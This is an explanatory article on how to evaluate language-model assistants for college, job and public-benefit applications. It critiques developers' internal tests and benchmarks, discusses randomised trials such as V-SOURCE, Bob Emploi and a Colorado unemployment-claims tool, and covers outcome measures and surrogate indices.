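# Evaluating language-model assistants for high-stakes applications: randomised trials, outcome tracking and user studies

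## What application assistants do and how their makers test them

An application assistant is a program that uses a language model to help someone prepare an application that another person or office will decide. The applicant may use it directly, or a counsellor or caseworker may use it while helping them. The main uses so far are college admission, jobs and public benefits. Evaluating such a tool properly means finding out whether applicants end up better off, with a place, a job or a benefit they would otherwise have missed. Developers have mostly checked whether the software behaves as they intended, which is easier, but a tool can pass all of those checks without helping anybody.

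College application assistants answer questions about requirements and deadlines, comment on essays or help with the forms themselves. Prepory, an admissions-coaching company, offers a chatbot called Rory that draws its answers from the firm's own playbook. Job application assistants automate more of the process. Simplify's browser extension fills in employers' forms with one click and tailors the applicant's résumé, and some competing products also submit the application. In public benefits, officials are often the users. Code for America, a civic-technology nonprofit, is working with the AI company Anthropic on the SNAP Policy Navigator, which looks up federal, state and county rules for caseworkers. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the main food benefit in the United States. According to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support*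 (2026), the tool is meant to help eligibility staff interpret complex federal rules as those rules change.

Errors matter more here than in most uses of a chatbot, because deadlines pass and a submitted form is often final. Harvard College does not let applicants change the Common Application, a form used by many American colleges, after they submit it. Dartmouth's *I made a mistake on my application* gives the same rule. Both colleges let applicants upload a correction, but it does not replace the original. AAMC's *Post-submission Changes* lists the few sections that medical school applicants may still change, such as contact details and the date of the next admission test. They cannot change essays or coursework. Applicants to Ontario universities, however, can log back in and edit most of their form after paying, as OUAC's *How to Edit Your Application* explains.

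*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that the programme's national payment error rate was 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. This rate includes both overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional. An underpaid household goes short of money for food, and an overpaid one may later have to repay the excess.

### From uploaded documents to a suggested answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Predicting text does not itself involve checking facts, so a model that was never given a college's deadline may still produce a plausible date.

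The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question, adds them to the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them. This helps a good deal, but it can also introduce new errors when the search returns the wrong passage or an outdated one.

EZCollegeApp is an open-source assistant for American college applications that its developers described in 2026. A student uploads a transcript, a CV, a list of activities and perhaps some old essays. The system extracts the text, has a language model sort it into categories such as grades and awards, splits it into passages of roughly 200 to 350 words and indexes them. A separate crawler collects pages from colleges' admissions sites, typically up to 50 per college, plus lists of frequently asked questions and forum threads. The system labels each passage by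 origin and uses the forums only when it finds nothing convincing in the more official material.

The next step is filling in the form. Different colleges ask for the same thing in different words, so the developers wrote a master list of fields and had the software match each box on the page to one of them. The software first looks for known keywords in the box's label. If that fails, it uses the surrounding text, so that "Start date" under a heading about extracurricular activities is matched to the start of an activity rather than the start of high school. If that also fails, it scores how closely the question resembles each field's description and accepts a match only above a set threshold. The developers call this approach "mapping-first" because the software works out what a question means before the model writes anything.

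The system retrieves passages from the student's documents only at this stage, then asks the model for an answer with numbered citations, in the format the box requires. If the documents do not contain the answer, the model has instructions to return a marker that indicates this, and the student has to fill in the box. Otherwise, a suggestion appears next to the box for the student to copy and paste. Only the student can submit the form. The developers also say that the system does not draft essays, partly because many universities regard that as cheating.

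### What EZCollegeApp's developers measured

An internal test is a check that a developer runs without real applicants. Some check one component, such as the one that reads scanned pages. In others, developers run the whole system on invented applicants, score its answers against a key, or ask a few people to rate the output. EZCollegeApp's developers did nearly all of this, so their results give a fair picture of common practice.

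Every student in the tests was synthetic. The developers used an image-editing model to fill templates of real transcripts, score reports and certificates with invented names and marks. The school names came from a list of American high schools. A complete package held a transcript, reports from four kinds of exam (ACT, SAT, AP and IB), a certificate and a photograph of an activity. Grades were mostly As and Bs, and a script deleted incomplete packages. Using synthetic data protects privacy and makes the tests repeatable, but the resulting applicants are unusual, because few real students have sat all four kinds of exam. The students who most need help with a form are also likely to be the ones whose paperwork is missing or badly scanned. The developers count completeness as an advantage of synthetic data, but they also acknowledge that the system depends heavily on the quality of what users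 upload.

| What the developers checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of document passages | one test user, three files | 144 passages, all retrievable |
| General questions filled | one test user, 50 questions | 42 (84%) |
| Questions filled on colleges' own forms | the test user, five colleges | 78% on average |
| Answers with at least one valid citation | the test user's answers | 98% |
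| Citations relevant to the answer | the test user's answers | 92% |
| Answers useful / clear / well grounded | 50 filled forms, ten raters | 82% / 88% / 90% |
| Correction easy | ten raters | "85% of evaluators" |
| Citations transparent | ten raters | "87% of evaluators" |
| Citations increase trust | ten raters | "89% of evaluators" |

The fill rate, the main result, counts the questions that received an answer, right or wrong. A system that guessed at everything would fill 100% of the form. The developers say that they also measured accuracy, but they report no figure for it, even though they invented the test student and so knew the correct answers. Some questions should be left blank, such as one about criminal convictions when the student has uploaded no legal documents. In the developers' tests, the system flagged 15–20% of questions as unanswerable, so a fill rate of 84% might be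 close to perfect or well short of it. A test with one user also cannot show how much the rate varies between applicants.

The 78% for colleges' own forms may include credit for writing essays, which the developers say the system should refuse to do. The test for these forms checks that the system produces longer, more detailed responses to essay prompts, but it is unclear whether these responses count towards the 78%.

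The two citation figures measure less than their names suggest. A citation counted as valid if its number pointed to a stored passage with a proper source attached. It counted as relevant if a program gave the wording of the passage and the answer a similarity score above 0.7, but a passage can closely resemble an answer and still contradict it.

For the human evaluation, the developers recruited five students and five counsellors to rate answers on a five-point scale. The answers came from 50 filled forms covering five simulated students and ten colleges, and the percentages are the share of scores that were 4 or 5. The raters also corrected some answers, which took 15–20 seconds each, compared with two to three minutes to write one from scratch. This saves a lot of time if the reviewer catches the mistakes. But because the students were simulated, no rater could notice a wrong award or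 date as a real applicant might.

The last three rows of the table also report percentages that ten evaluators could not produce, such as "89% of evaluators", because shares of ten people are multiples of 10%. Dropouts could explain the 89%, since eight out of nine rounds to that figure, but no group of ten or fewer gives 85% or 87%. Perhaps the developers were counting ratings instead of people, but they do not explain the denominator, and elsewhere they present the 89% as a result from "user studies". They call all of these results preliminary, and the results should be treated that way.

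Two other tests have no reported results. One covers 20 cases of conditional logic, such as whether a visa question appears after a student says they are not a US citizen. The other tests whether the system's behaviour changes when a single attribute, such as race or gender, is exposed. Both are sensible checks, and the second could matter a lot for fairness.

### An outside test, on food benefits

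Developers choose their own internal tests, so a test designed by someone else is stronger evidence. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, is one such benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. It contains 459 questions about SNAP from all 50 states and two territories. SNAP policy specialists validated about seven criteria for each answer, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. Published scores use a random half of the questions.

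Vals AI tested general-purpose models, not purpose-built assistants, under four conditions: alone, with web search, in a conversation where the model could ask follow-up questions, and with both. A language model, rather than a person, played the client, and another graded the answers. The grader agreed with experts on 80.6% of criteria in a sample that both had graded, so small differences in score between models deserve little weight.

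When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best score was 71.7%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with both search and conversation. Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model was good enough to trust with SNAP guidance. It has since archived that version with a notice that performance on it had "saturated". That is an odd description, because the word normally means that the leading models have almost full marks, and the best score left more than a quarter of the criteria unmet. Retiring old tests is still good practice. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) argues that outdated benchmarks often inflate performance, and that AI companies have little incentive to drop those that make their models look good.

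The current version is 1.1. Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 5 first on 12 October 2026, with 76.93%, and its *Vals Public Sector* page still showed the model leading in November, at 77%. The test has changed since June, so the five-point difference since then can't be read as a five-point improvement. With search and conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.1% on the first version and 68.1% on the second. With neither, its score fell from 53.1% to 36.6%. Letting models ask follow-up questions also helped more in the second version, adding 24.5 points on average, compared with about 7 in the first.

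A sample conversation published by Vals AI shows that a benchmark score can fail to reflect an answer's consequences for the client. The simulated client asks how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The model replies that some states cancel money 274 days after depositing it, while others count from the last purchase. It adds that it cannot find out which rule Missouri uses and advises the client to assume the stricter one, which is Missouri's rule according to the benchmark's notes. The answer met only three of the five criteria, or 60%, but a client who followed it would lose nothing. Another answer could meet four criteria and still get a fact wrong that leaves somebody without a month of food. Vals AI acknowledges this problem and wants future versions to classify questions by their stakes. The score also omits waiting time, and Claude Opus 5 needed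 about half an hour of working time per question.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how well models calculate exact tax and benefit amounts for 100 households. In its snapshot of 30 September 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, got 95.0% of the amounts right. The same model ranks 40th on Public Benefits Bench, with 56.63%. Calculating an amount from a tidy description of a household takes different skills from drawing the facts out of a worried client and then finding the county's procedure, so neither score is a general measure of the model's accuracy on benefits.

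### What such tests can settle

Tests of this kind are worth running often. They can establish that a parser reads a transcript, that dates come out in the format the form requires, and that last week's update has not broken something that used to work (a regression). A typical automated test describes a jobless person in Texas with $10,000 in the bank, asks whether they can get SNAP, and passes the reply only if it contains "NO". For the same person in California, the expected answer is "YES". A developer can run hundreds of these tests overnight. They also show progress over time. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put a single question about SNAP asset limits to about 45 models and found that the newer ones answered it much better. Some developers test for more than correctness. *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, by Propel, which makes an app for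 people on benefits, also considers whether the user can act on an answer and whether it might harm them.

Testing an assistant on invented students can identify a tool bad enough to reject, but it cannot show that a tool helps, because no real applicants take part. Real applicants may ignore a correct suggestion, paste in a wrong one, or give up before finishing the form. The college or agency then makes its own decision. Some of the people who succeed with an assistant would also have succeeded without it, and these tests cannot measure how many.

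The standard way to deal with that last difficulty is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who is offered the assistant. Suppose a lottery splits several thousand applicants into two halves, and 60% of those offered the assistant enrol in college, against 55% of the rest. The two halves should be about equal in ambition, grades and parental help, since only the lottery separated them. The gap of 5 percentage points is therefore an estimate of the offer's effect, with some error due to chance.

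EZCollegeApp's developers did not run such a trial, and they describe their evaluation as limited in scope. They call for large user studies with actual college applicants, tracking of those applicants' outcomes over time, and comparisons with human counsellors and other software. For stronger evidence of the system's effect, they ask for randomised controlled trials or A/B tests (the software industry's name for the same idea) with real users.

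## What counts as a successful application

A randomised trial needs a real-world outcome to measure, and an application has several. The applicant starts the form, completes it and submits it before the deadline. A college, employer or agency then makes a decision. If it approves the application, the applicant still has to take up the place, job or benefit, keep it, and gain something from it, such as a degree, a wage or enough to eat. Fewer applicants remain after each stage, and help that gets more people through one stage may not get more through the next. Whether an assistant looks useful can therefore depend on which stage the evaluator measures.

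### Favourable decisions and correct ones

Developers' internal tests mostly check for good answers, meaning answers that are true, address the question and fit the space on the form. A good application is a complete set of good answers, submitted on time, that gives an accurate and persuasive picture of the applicant. Someone else then decides whether to approve it. A favourable decision is an approval, while a correct decision is the one the rules require given the true facts, which may be a refusal. Applicants want a better life than they would have had otherwise, and even a decision that is both favourable and correct does not guarantee that.

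A correct decision is easiest to define for public benefits, because the law sets out who is entitled to what. A reviewer who knows a household's circumstances can usually tell whether the agency decided correctly. Selective colleges and employers often have more suitable applicants than places, and no rule determines which of them to accept. For those decisions, an evaluator can usually check only whether the applicant met the published requirements and whether the people deciding had true information.

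An assistant can raise approvals in good ways and bad ones. Suppose 100 households apply for food benefits. Seventy are entitled to them, and the agency approves 60 of those 70 and nobody else. One assistant helps six of the ten wrongly refused households find a missing payslip. Another leads six households that are not entitled to leave out part of their income. Approvals rise to 66 in both cases, so evaluators can't tell from the approval rate that the first assistant prevented six mistakes and the second caused six. They have to check a sample of cases against the households' real circumstances.

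### Where a yes can mislead

A household in the second group may later have to repay the money. It had the money for a while, perhaps when it badly needed it, but a debt to the state a year later could leave it worse off than a prompt refusal would have. This case would count as a success in a trial that ends at approval. It makes more sense to count it as a harm, record how much the agency reclaims, and follow households long enough to see whether they have to repay.

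An offer won by misstatement is harder to detect. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026), the paper on EZCollegeApp, lists misrepresentation of a student's qualifications among the possible consequences of a model's errors. For example, a model asked to make a list of activities more impressive might change "member of the debating club" to "captain", and the student might submit it without noticing. The college may withdraw the offer if it finds out, but if it never does, the case will look like a success in the data, however long the follow-up. Evaluators therefore have to compare a sample of submitted applications with the applicants' own documents, and count false statements as harms whether or not anyone else discovers them.

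A truthful application can win a place at a college where few students graduate. The student might do well there, but might also leave with debts and no degree. Waiting to see who graduates takes years, so evaluators sometimes use the college's graduation rate in the meantime. *Virtual Advising for High-Achieving High School Students* (Bettinger, 2019) reports a trial with about 16,000 students from low- and middle-income families, in which human advisers offered remote counselling to a randomly chosen group. The offer had no effect on how many students enrolled in college, but it raised enrolment at colleges with high graduation rates by 2.7 percentage points, a gain that a count of all enrolments would have missed. The type of college also seems to affect whether students graduate. *Intensive advising significantly increases bachelor's degree attainment among lower-income students* (Education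 Research Report, 2025) reports that more students earned degrees in a separate trial of intensive human advising, mainly because they had started at better colleges. A college's graduation rate is still an imperfect guide to any one student's prospects, since it partly reflects whom the college admits.

Sometimes the best advice is not to apply, for example when someone's income is far above the limit for a benefit. An evaluation that measures success by the number of applications would count this advice as a failure. But the same advice may be the most harmful thing an assistant can tell someone who is entitled to the benefit, because without an application there is no refusal to appeal against. Evaluators need to track people who never apply, and check whether a sample of those the assistant discouraged would have qualified.

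### Applications, acceptances and people

Success rates also depend on whether the evaluator divides acceptances by applications or by people. Suppose 100 people without an assistant send 500 applications and get 100 acceptances, while 100 similar people with an assistant send 1,000 applications and get 120 acceptances. The group with the assistant has a lower acceptance rate per application (12% rather than 20%) but more acceptances per person (1.2 rather than 1).

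| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Applications sent | 500 | 1,000 |
| Acceptances | 100 | 120 |
| Acceptances per application | 20% | 12% |
| Acceptances per person | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| People with at least one offer | 60 | 66 |

The assistant seems to have made results much worse per application but better per person, since six more people have an offer. The per-person result is closer to what applicants care about, because most of them can take only one place and a tenth rejection matters little if they also have an offer they want. However, it took 500 extra applications to give six more people an offer, or about 83 per person, and somebody had to pay the fees and read the forms. If places are limited, the six may also have displaced other applicants.

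An acceptance rate can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people would normally apply and 60 of them would get an offer, a rate of 75%. An assistant then discourages the 20 weakest from applying. Of the 60 who still apply, 55 get an offer, so the rate rises to 92%, although the assistant has helped nobody and five of the people it discouraged would have got an offer. The safest denominator is everyone who was offered the assistant, including those who never used it or never applied, because the assistant cannot change who is in that group.

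The same problem arises when good advice leads students to aim higher. *Does Virtual Advising Increase College Enrollment?* (Phillips and Reber, 2019) tested V-SOURCE, an advising programme for high school students in California. Among students without the programme, 44.5% applied to at least one University of California campus and 29.5% were admitted to at least one, a success rate of about 66% among applicants. Among students with a V-SOURCE adviser, the share applying was 4.4 percentage points higher and the share admitted was 1.3 points higher. Only about 30% of the extra applicants got in, which lowered the success rate among applicants to about 63%, even though slightly more students had an offer. The rise in offers was small enough to be due to chance, but the arithmetic would be the same if it were certain. A lower success rate is to be expected when students apply for places they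 would otherwise have ruled out.

### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Final outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so most evaluations rely on a proxy outcome, an earlier and easier measure used in their place. For example, the number of applications a student submits is a proxy for offers, which are a proxy for degrees. A correlation between a proxy and the final outcome does not show that improving the proxy will improve the outcome. Students who submit many applications may be more likely to graduate, but getting a student to submit more may not raise that student's chance of graduating.

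Statisticians call a proxy a valid surrogate if they can infer a treatment's effect on the final outcome from its effect on the proxy. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for using surrogates when a trial has only early measures but older records have both them and final outcomes.

- **Unconfoundedness:** the people with and without the treatment are comparable, once the evaluator has adjusted for known background differences. Random assignment takes care of this.
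- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same background and the same early measures, those who had the treatment and those who did not have the same distribution of final outcomes. The treatment must have no other route to the final outcome, and no hidden cause may affect both the early measures and the final outcome.
- **Comparability:** given background and early measures, final outcomes follow the same pattern in the trial as in the older records.

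A single early measure rarely meets the second condition, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. The index is E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], the average final outcome *Y* among people in the older records with given early measures *S* and background *X*. The evaluator estimates it from those records, calculates it for everyone in the trial, and compares the treated group's average with the control group's. If the three conditions hold, the difference is an unbiased estimate of the long-term effect.

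In the simplest version, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose that in a college's past records, enrolling in the first autumn adds 20 percentage points to a student's chance of a degree, and still being enrolled in the second autumn adds another 40. An assistant raises first-autumn enrolment by 5 points and second-autumn enrolment by 3. The predicted effect on degrees is 0.20 × 5 + 0.40 × 3, or 2.2 points. Taking the weights from data is better than letting the evaluator choose them after seeing which early results look good.

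Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how a surrogate can fail. When adverts are informative, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks seem a reasonable surrogate for sales. A clickbait advert gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so that relationship no longer holds. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error. Something similar could easily happen with application assistants. Sending 20 applications was a sign of determination when each form took an hour, but it is a much weaker sign once software can fill in a form with one click. An index built on older records would therefore be too optimistic.

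Hidden causes can bias the estimate even if the whole effect runs through the early measures. Motivated students may both finish more applications and do better at college, so the older records would exaggerate how much finishing an application helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such confounding can cause overestimates and even a "surrogate paradox", in which a change to a product raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. Statisticians are developing methods that allow for hidden causes, including the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), but these require their own assumptions.

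Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a job-training programme that ran in California in the 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 welfare recipients had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had nine years of data on them. Over those years, the programme raised the share of people in work each quarter by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues then estimated this effect without using Riverside's later data. They used records from 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt related to employment over the full nine years, and applied that relationship to Riverside's early data.

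With six quarters of data, the index gave an effect of 6.1 points, very close to the true effect, but with one quarter it gave only 1.1. If the average effect over the first six quarters had been assumed to last, the estimate would have been 11.7 points, which is much too high because the programme's effect faded with time.

This was a fairly easy test, however. The first six quarters are part of the nine-year average, and early employment is a good guide to later employment. It is much harder to predict from a completed form whether someone will earn a degree. Athey and colleagues could also see that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results for comparison. Even here, the comparability condition failed a statistical test, although the discrepancy was only about one point. Without the surrogacy condition, the six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything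 from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Nearly all the precision therefore comes from that condition, which an evaluator with only short-term data cannot test directly.

Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Such indices are hard to produce for application assistants. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) points out that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components, and many organisations have too few. But even one long-run experiment can be used to check an existing index, so a developer that follows one group of applicants for years could learn how far to trust its shorter trials.

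### Two trials in which only the early measures improved

V-SOURCE improved a proxy without detectably changing the outcome. The nonprofit EdBoost designed it for students at California high schools with mostly low-income students. It lasted 15 months and tested two kinds of help, neither of which used a language model. Some students got a website, automated reminders and $20 gift cards for completing steps such as taking an admission test. Others also got a human adviser who kept in touch by phone, text and email. The programme cost about $84 per student without an adviser and $529 with one. Phillips and Reber analysed results for 6,640 students, including the control group.

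| Stage | Control group | Change with an adviser (points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the SAT or ACT | 82.9% | +2.4 | ±2.0 |
| Applied to a four-year college | 77.9% | +3.4 | ±2.2 |
| Got into one | 67.3% | +1.7 | ±2.5 |
| Enrolled in one | 43.3% | +0.7 | ±2.5 |
| Enrolled in one in both the first and second autumn | 36.7% | +1.8 | ±2.5 |

The first three rows come from a survey of the students. The last two come from a national enrolment database that misses some students, so part of the drop between offers and enrolment reflects missing records. Only the rise in applications remains statistically significant after Phillips and Reber adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. Students in the programme felt better informed and better supported than the control group did, and 86% of those with an adviser called the adviser helpful or very helpful. V-SOURCE would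 therefore have looked successful if it had been evaluated by satisfaction or by applications.

The extra applications may still have led to some extra enrolment. In the control group, the number of students who enrolled in a four-year college was a little over half the number who applied to one. If the extra applicants had enrolled at the same rate, enrolment would have risen by about 1.9 points, which is well within the trial's margin of error. So the trial rules out a large effect on enrolment (above 3.2 points) but not the modest one that the rise in applications might lead one to expect. Effects tend to shrink from one step to the next, so a trial big enough to detect a change in applications may be too small to detect the resulting change in enrolment.

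Phillips and Reber suggest some reasons for the result. The students had volunteered and were probably better organised than most; 79% of the control group filed their federal financial aid form on time without the programme. Remote help may also lack something that makes in-person advising more effective.

The trial of Bob Emploi, a French website for jobseekers, was large enough to avoid most of this uncertainty. The site analysed data from the public employment agency and gave each user an estimate of their chances of finding work, advice on which occupations and places to consider, a plan and regular encouragement. It did not list vacancies, and it was an older kind of automated system that did not generate text as a language model does. The head of the nonprofit that built it had said it could lower unemployment by up to 10%.

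Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022), in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, followed 212,277 jobseekers. A randomly selected 56% received an invitation to an information session about the site and three emails encouraging them to sign up. In a survey six months later, the invited group was slightly more likely to report using personal contacts (up 1.7 points from 62.3%) and following up with employers after applying (up 1.0 point from 42.1%). They felt a little more supported in their search but a little less motivated, and they did not spend more hours looking for work.

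The invitation had no detectable effect on employment. Within 18 months, 59.1% of the control group had found some work, and the invited group's rate was 0.02 percentage points higher. Ben Dhia and colleagues can rule out an increase of more than 0.4 points. They also found no effect on stable jobs, defined as contracts of more than six months. They can rule out a reduction in unemployment of more than two days per person, against an average of 419 days in the control group.

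These figures cover everyone invited, but only about 27% attended a session or opened an account, and 13% opened an account. For the 27%, the estimated effect is still close to zero but less certain, and a gain of up to about 1.6 percentage points in the share finding work remains possible. The trial is strong evidence that inviting jobseekers to such a site does little to cut unemployment, and somewhat weaker evidence about the site's effect on people who used it. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, suggests that coaching may need to come with recommendations of specific jobs. An assistant that finds vacancies and fills in the forms would do more than Bob Emploi did and might have better results, but an increase in applications would not be enough to show that.

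### Outcomes to measure for colleges, jobs and benefits

The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that one of them will look good by chance. In the version of V-SOURCE without an adviser, enrolment at the University of California rose by 1.6 points. That increase would be statistically significant if it were the only outcome, but it is not once Phillips and Reber adjust for the others. Researchers usually guard against this problem by naming one primary outcome before the trial starts and judging the assistant mainly by that. Secondary outcomes help explain the result, and harm outcomes record what went wrong.

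The table gives one defensible set. Every percentage should be a share of everyone offered the assistant, or of everyone in the control group.

| | College | Job | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary** | Enrolled at a college above a set graduation rate, and still enrolled in the second autumn | Found a job within 12 months and still in work six months after starting it | Entitled to the benefit and receiving the correct amount three months after seeking help |
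| **Secondary** | On-time applications; at least one offer; financial aid; cost to the student; degree | Interviews; any job; days unemployed; earnings; hours spent applying | Complete application; days until first payment; benefit kept at the next review |
| **Harm** | False statements; missed deadlines; offers withdrawn; debt without a degree | False statements; offers withdrawn; worse pay than before; loss of motivation | False statements; money reclaimed; entitled people refused or put off applying |

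The college measure combines the type of college with whether the student stays enrolled for a year, because neither is a good measure alone. The threshold should suit the students in the trial. A cheap two-year course near home may be an excellent choice for someone who wants to learn a particular trade, but a threshold meant for four-year colleges would count it as a failure. The job measure adapts the French definition of a stable job, because many American jobs have no fixed contract length. It suits people who are out of work. For people who want a better job than the one they have, a rise in earnings would be a better primary outcome.

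For benefits, reviewers who do not know which households had the assistant should decide who was entitled, based on the facts when each household sought help. This takes more work than counting approvals, but it prevents wrongly granted benefits and overpayments from counting as successes. It also avoids lowering the score when the assistant advises a household with no entitlement against applying, because that household could not have counted as a success in either group.

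Results should report harms separately from benefits. Suppose that, for every 100 households offered help, six more receive what they are entitled to and two more have to repay money. Subtracting two from six would assume that an unexpected debt matters as much to a family as receiving its entitlement, which may not be true. The evaluator should decide how many cases of each harm would justify withdrawing the assistant before the trial starts, when nobody knows which threshold would favour the developer.

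## The control group: what applicants would have done anyway

Suppose 100 people use an assistant and 70 of them find a job within a year. If 66 would have found one without it, the assistant raised the total by four, but if 72 would have, it lowered the total by two. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the assistant. Nobody can observe it, because these people did use the assistant, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a control group of people who did not. The estimate is good only if the two groups would have done about equally well without the assistant.

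### Why AI users get more offers

People who choose not to use AI are easy to find, but they usually make a bad control group. ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer* (2026) reports that 76% of job seekers who often used AI in their search had received at least one offer, compared with 33% of those who avoided it. This gap of 43 percentage points has two parts:

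gap = (average effect of AI on its users) + (what users would have achieved without AI − what non-users achieved without it)

The second part is selection bias. The survey gives only the total, and several differences between the groups could account for much of it:

- Frequent users are probably better educated. AI use in the job search was 92% among people with graduate degrees and 60% among high school graduates.
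- They may be more likely to want office jobs, where hiring works differently. White-collar workers were about twice as likely to get AI tools and training from their employer (41% against 19%).
- They may have more money, contacts and confidence, as ZipRecruiter itself suggests.
- They are somewhat more likely to be men. 42% of women avoided AI altogether, compared with 34% of men.
- They may search harder. Someone who applies for more jobs has more chances of an offer and more reasons to try AI.
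- They may have searched for longer, which also allows more time both to get an offer and to take up AI.

ZipRecruiter's *Job Seeker Confidence Survey* (2026), probably the source of the AI figures, covered more than 1,500 people in February and included only those who planned to find a new job within six months. This excluded people who had already accepted a good offer and stopped looking, so respondents may have turned down many of the offers they reported.

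If AI had no effect, a single trait could explain the whole gap only if it were at least 2.3 times as common among frequent users as among avoiders, because 76% is 2.3 times 33%. The difference between men and women is much too small for that, but the difference in effort could be large enough. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter writing tool that Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term remote work, introduced in April 2023. In the three months before the launch, workers who would later use the tool sent about 25 bids per active week, while workers who had access but never used it sent about 9. Bids succeeded at about the same rate in both groups (1.3% and 1.4%), so the future users were already winning about two and a half times as many jobs per active week.

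Evaluators can adjust for differences they have measured, such as education, but they rarely have good data on motivation or contacts. ZipRecruiter advises job seekers to use AI, but acknowledges on the same page that nobody has yet established a causal link between AI use and job search results.

### A trial in Colorado that beat the past but not the control group

Comparing results with records from before the tool arrived can give a different impression of the tool than a randomised trial does. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) found this when they used both methods to evaluate the same tool in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

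The tool was for adjudicators at the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, who decide unemployment insurance claims. It is therefore not an application assistant in the usual sense, but the trial is still useful here because it tested a language model on real benefit cases with a proper control group.

An adjudicator has to find out whether a claimant earned enough and lost the job through no fault of their own. When the claimant's account differs from the employer's, or leaves something out, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions. The tool helped write these questions. One model read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics and could add instructions. A second model drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Both models were small open models that ran inside the state's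 secure computing environment, because the claims data could not leave it. The researchers trained the question-writing model on 46,000 examples from claims that the department's most experienced adjudicators had handled.

Eight adjudicators took part, based on their interest, their availability and their managers' selection. Each worked on 10 past claims a week, all from people who had left their jobs voluntarily. Adjudicators were randomly assigned to start with or without the tool, and they switched every week. Each of the 200 claims in the sample went to two adjudicators with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts rather than 800, because one adjudicator was promoted and did not finish.

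Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim on a five-point scale, without knowing who or what had written them. They made 1,598 comparisons among four kinds of draft: adjudicators' drafts with the tool, adjudicators' drafts without it, the model's own drafts, and the questions the department had sent when it first handled the claim.

| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Which the reviewers preferred | p-value |
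|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone / historical | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31% | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator without the tool / historical | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with the tool / without it | 750 | No detectable difference | 0.37 |
| Adjudicator with the tool / model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Magesh and colleagues describe the model as significantly better than the historical record, but a p-value of 0.1 is weaker evidence than "significantly" normally implies.

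Adjudicators without the tool beat the historical record by at least as much as the model did, and in the trial's main comparison the tool improved neither quality nor speed. Drafting took an average of 4 seconds less with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Drafts with the tool were slightly longer, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, and adjudicators decided to follow up on 87% of claims in both conditions. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, so a department that had only the first row and a satisfaction survey might well have bought it.

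Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the unaided adjudicators did so well. They may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator in the records. They also had no backlog and saw each case presented more clearly than usual. And they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect). Any of these would have improved the drafts in both conditions, so anyone comparing the tool-assisted drafts with past records would have attributed all of that improvement to the tool.

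The tool may have reduced variation between adjudicators. Two of them said that it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' drafts below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This would be valuable if it held up, since a claimant's result should not depend on who handles the case. However, the finding rests on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answers to a survey taken after they had used the tool. Magesh and colleagues plausibly suggest that less experienced staff benefit most, and that the tool would help when a surge in claims forces an agency to hire quickly, but the trial did not test this.

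Eight adjudicators are too few to rule out a modest average benefit, and a newer, larger model might do better. The questions never went to real claimants, so the trial did not measure whether anyone got a faster or more accurate decision.

### No AI, usual access or a rival tool

The Colorado researchers could keep the tool away from the control group because it existed only in their test environment. Most applicants can now use a general chatbot for free, so anyone testing an application assistant has to decide what the control group may use, and that choice determines which effect the evaluation measures.

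| What the control group has | Question the trial answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Does AI help at all? | People refuse to take part or use AI anyway |
| Whatever they normally use | Does offering this assistant add anything? | The answer changes as general chatbots improve |
| A rival assistant | Which of the two is better? | Both could be useless or harmful |

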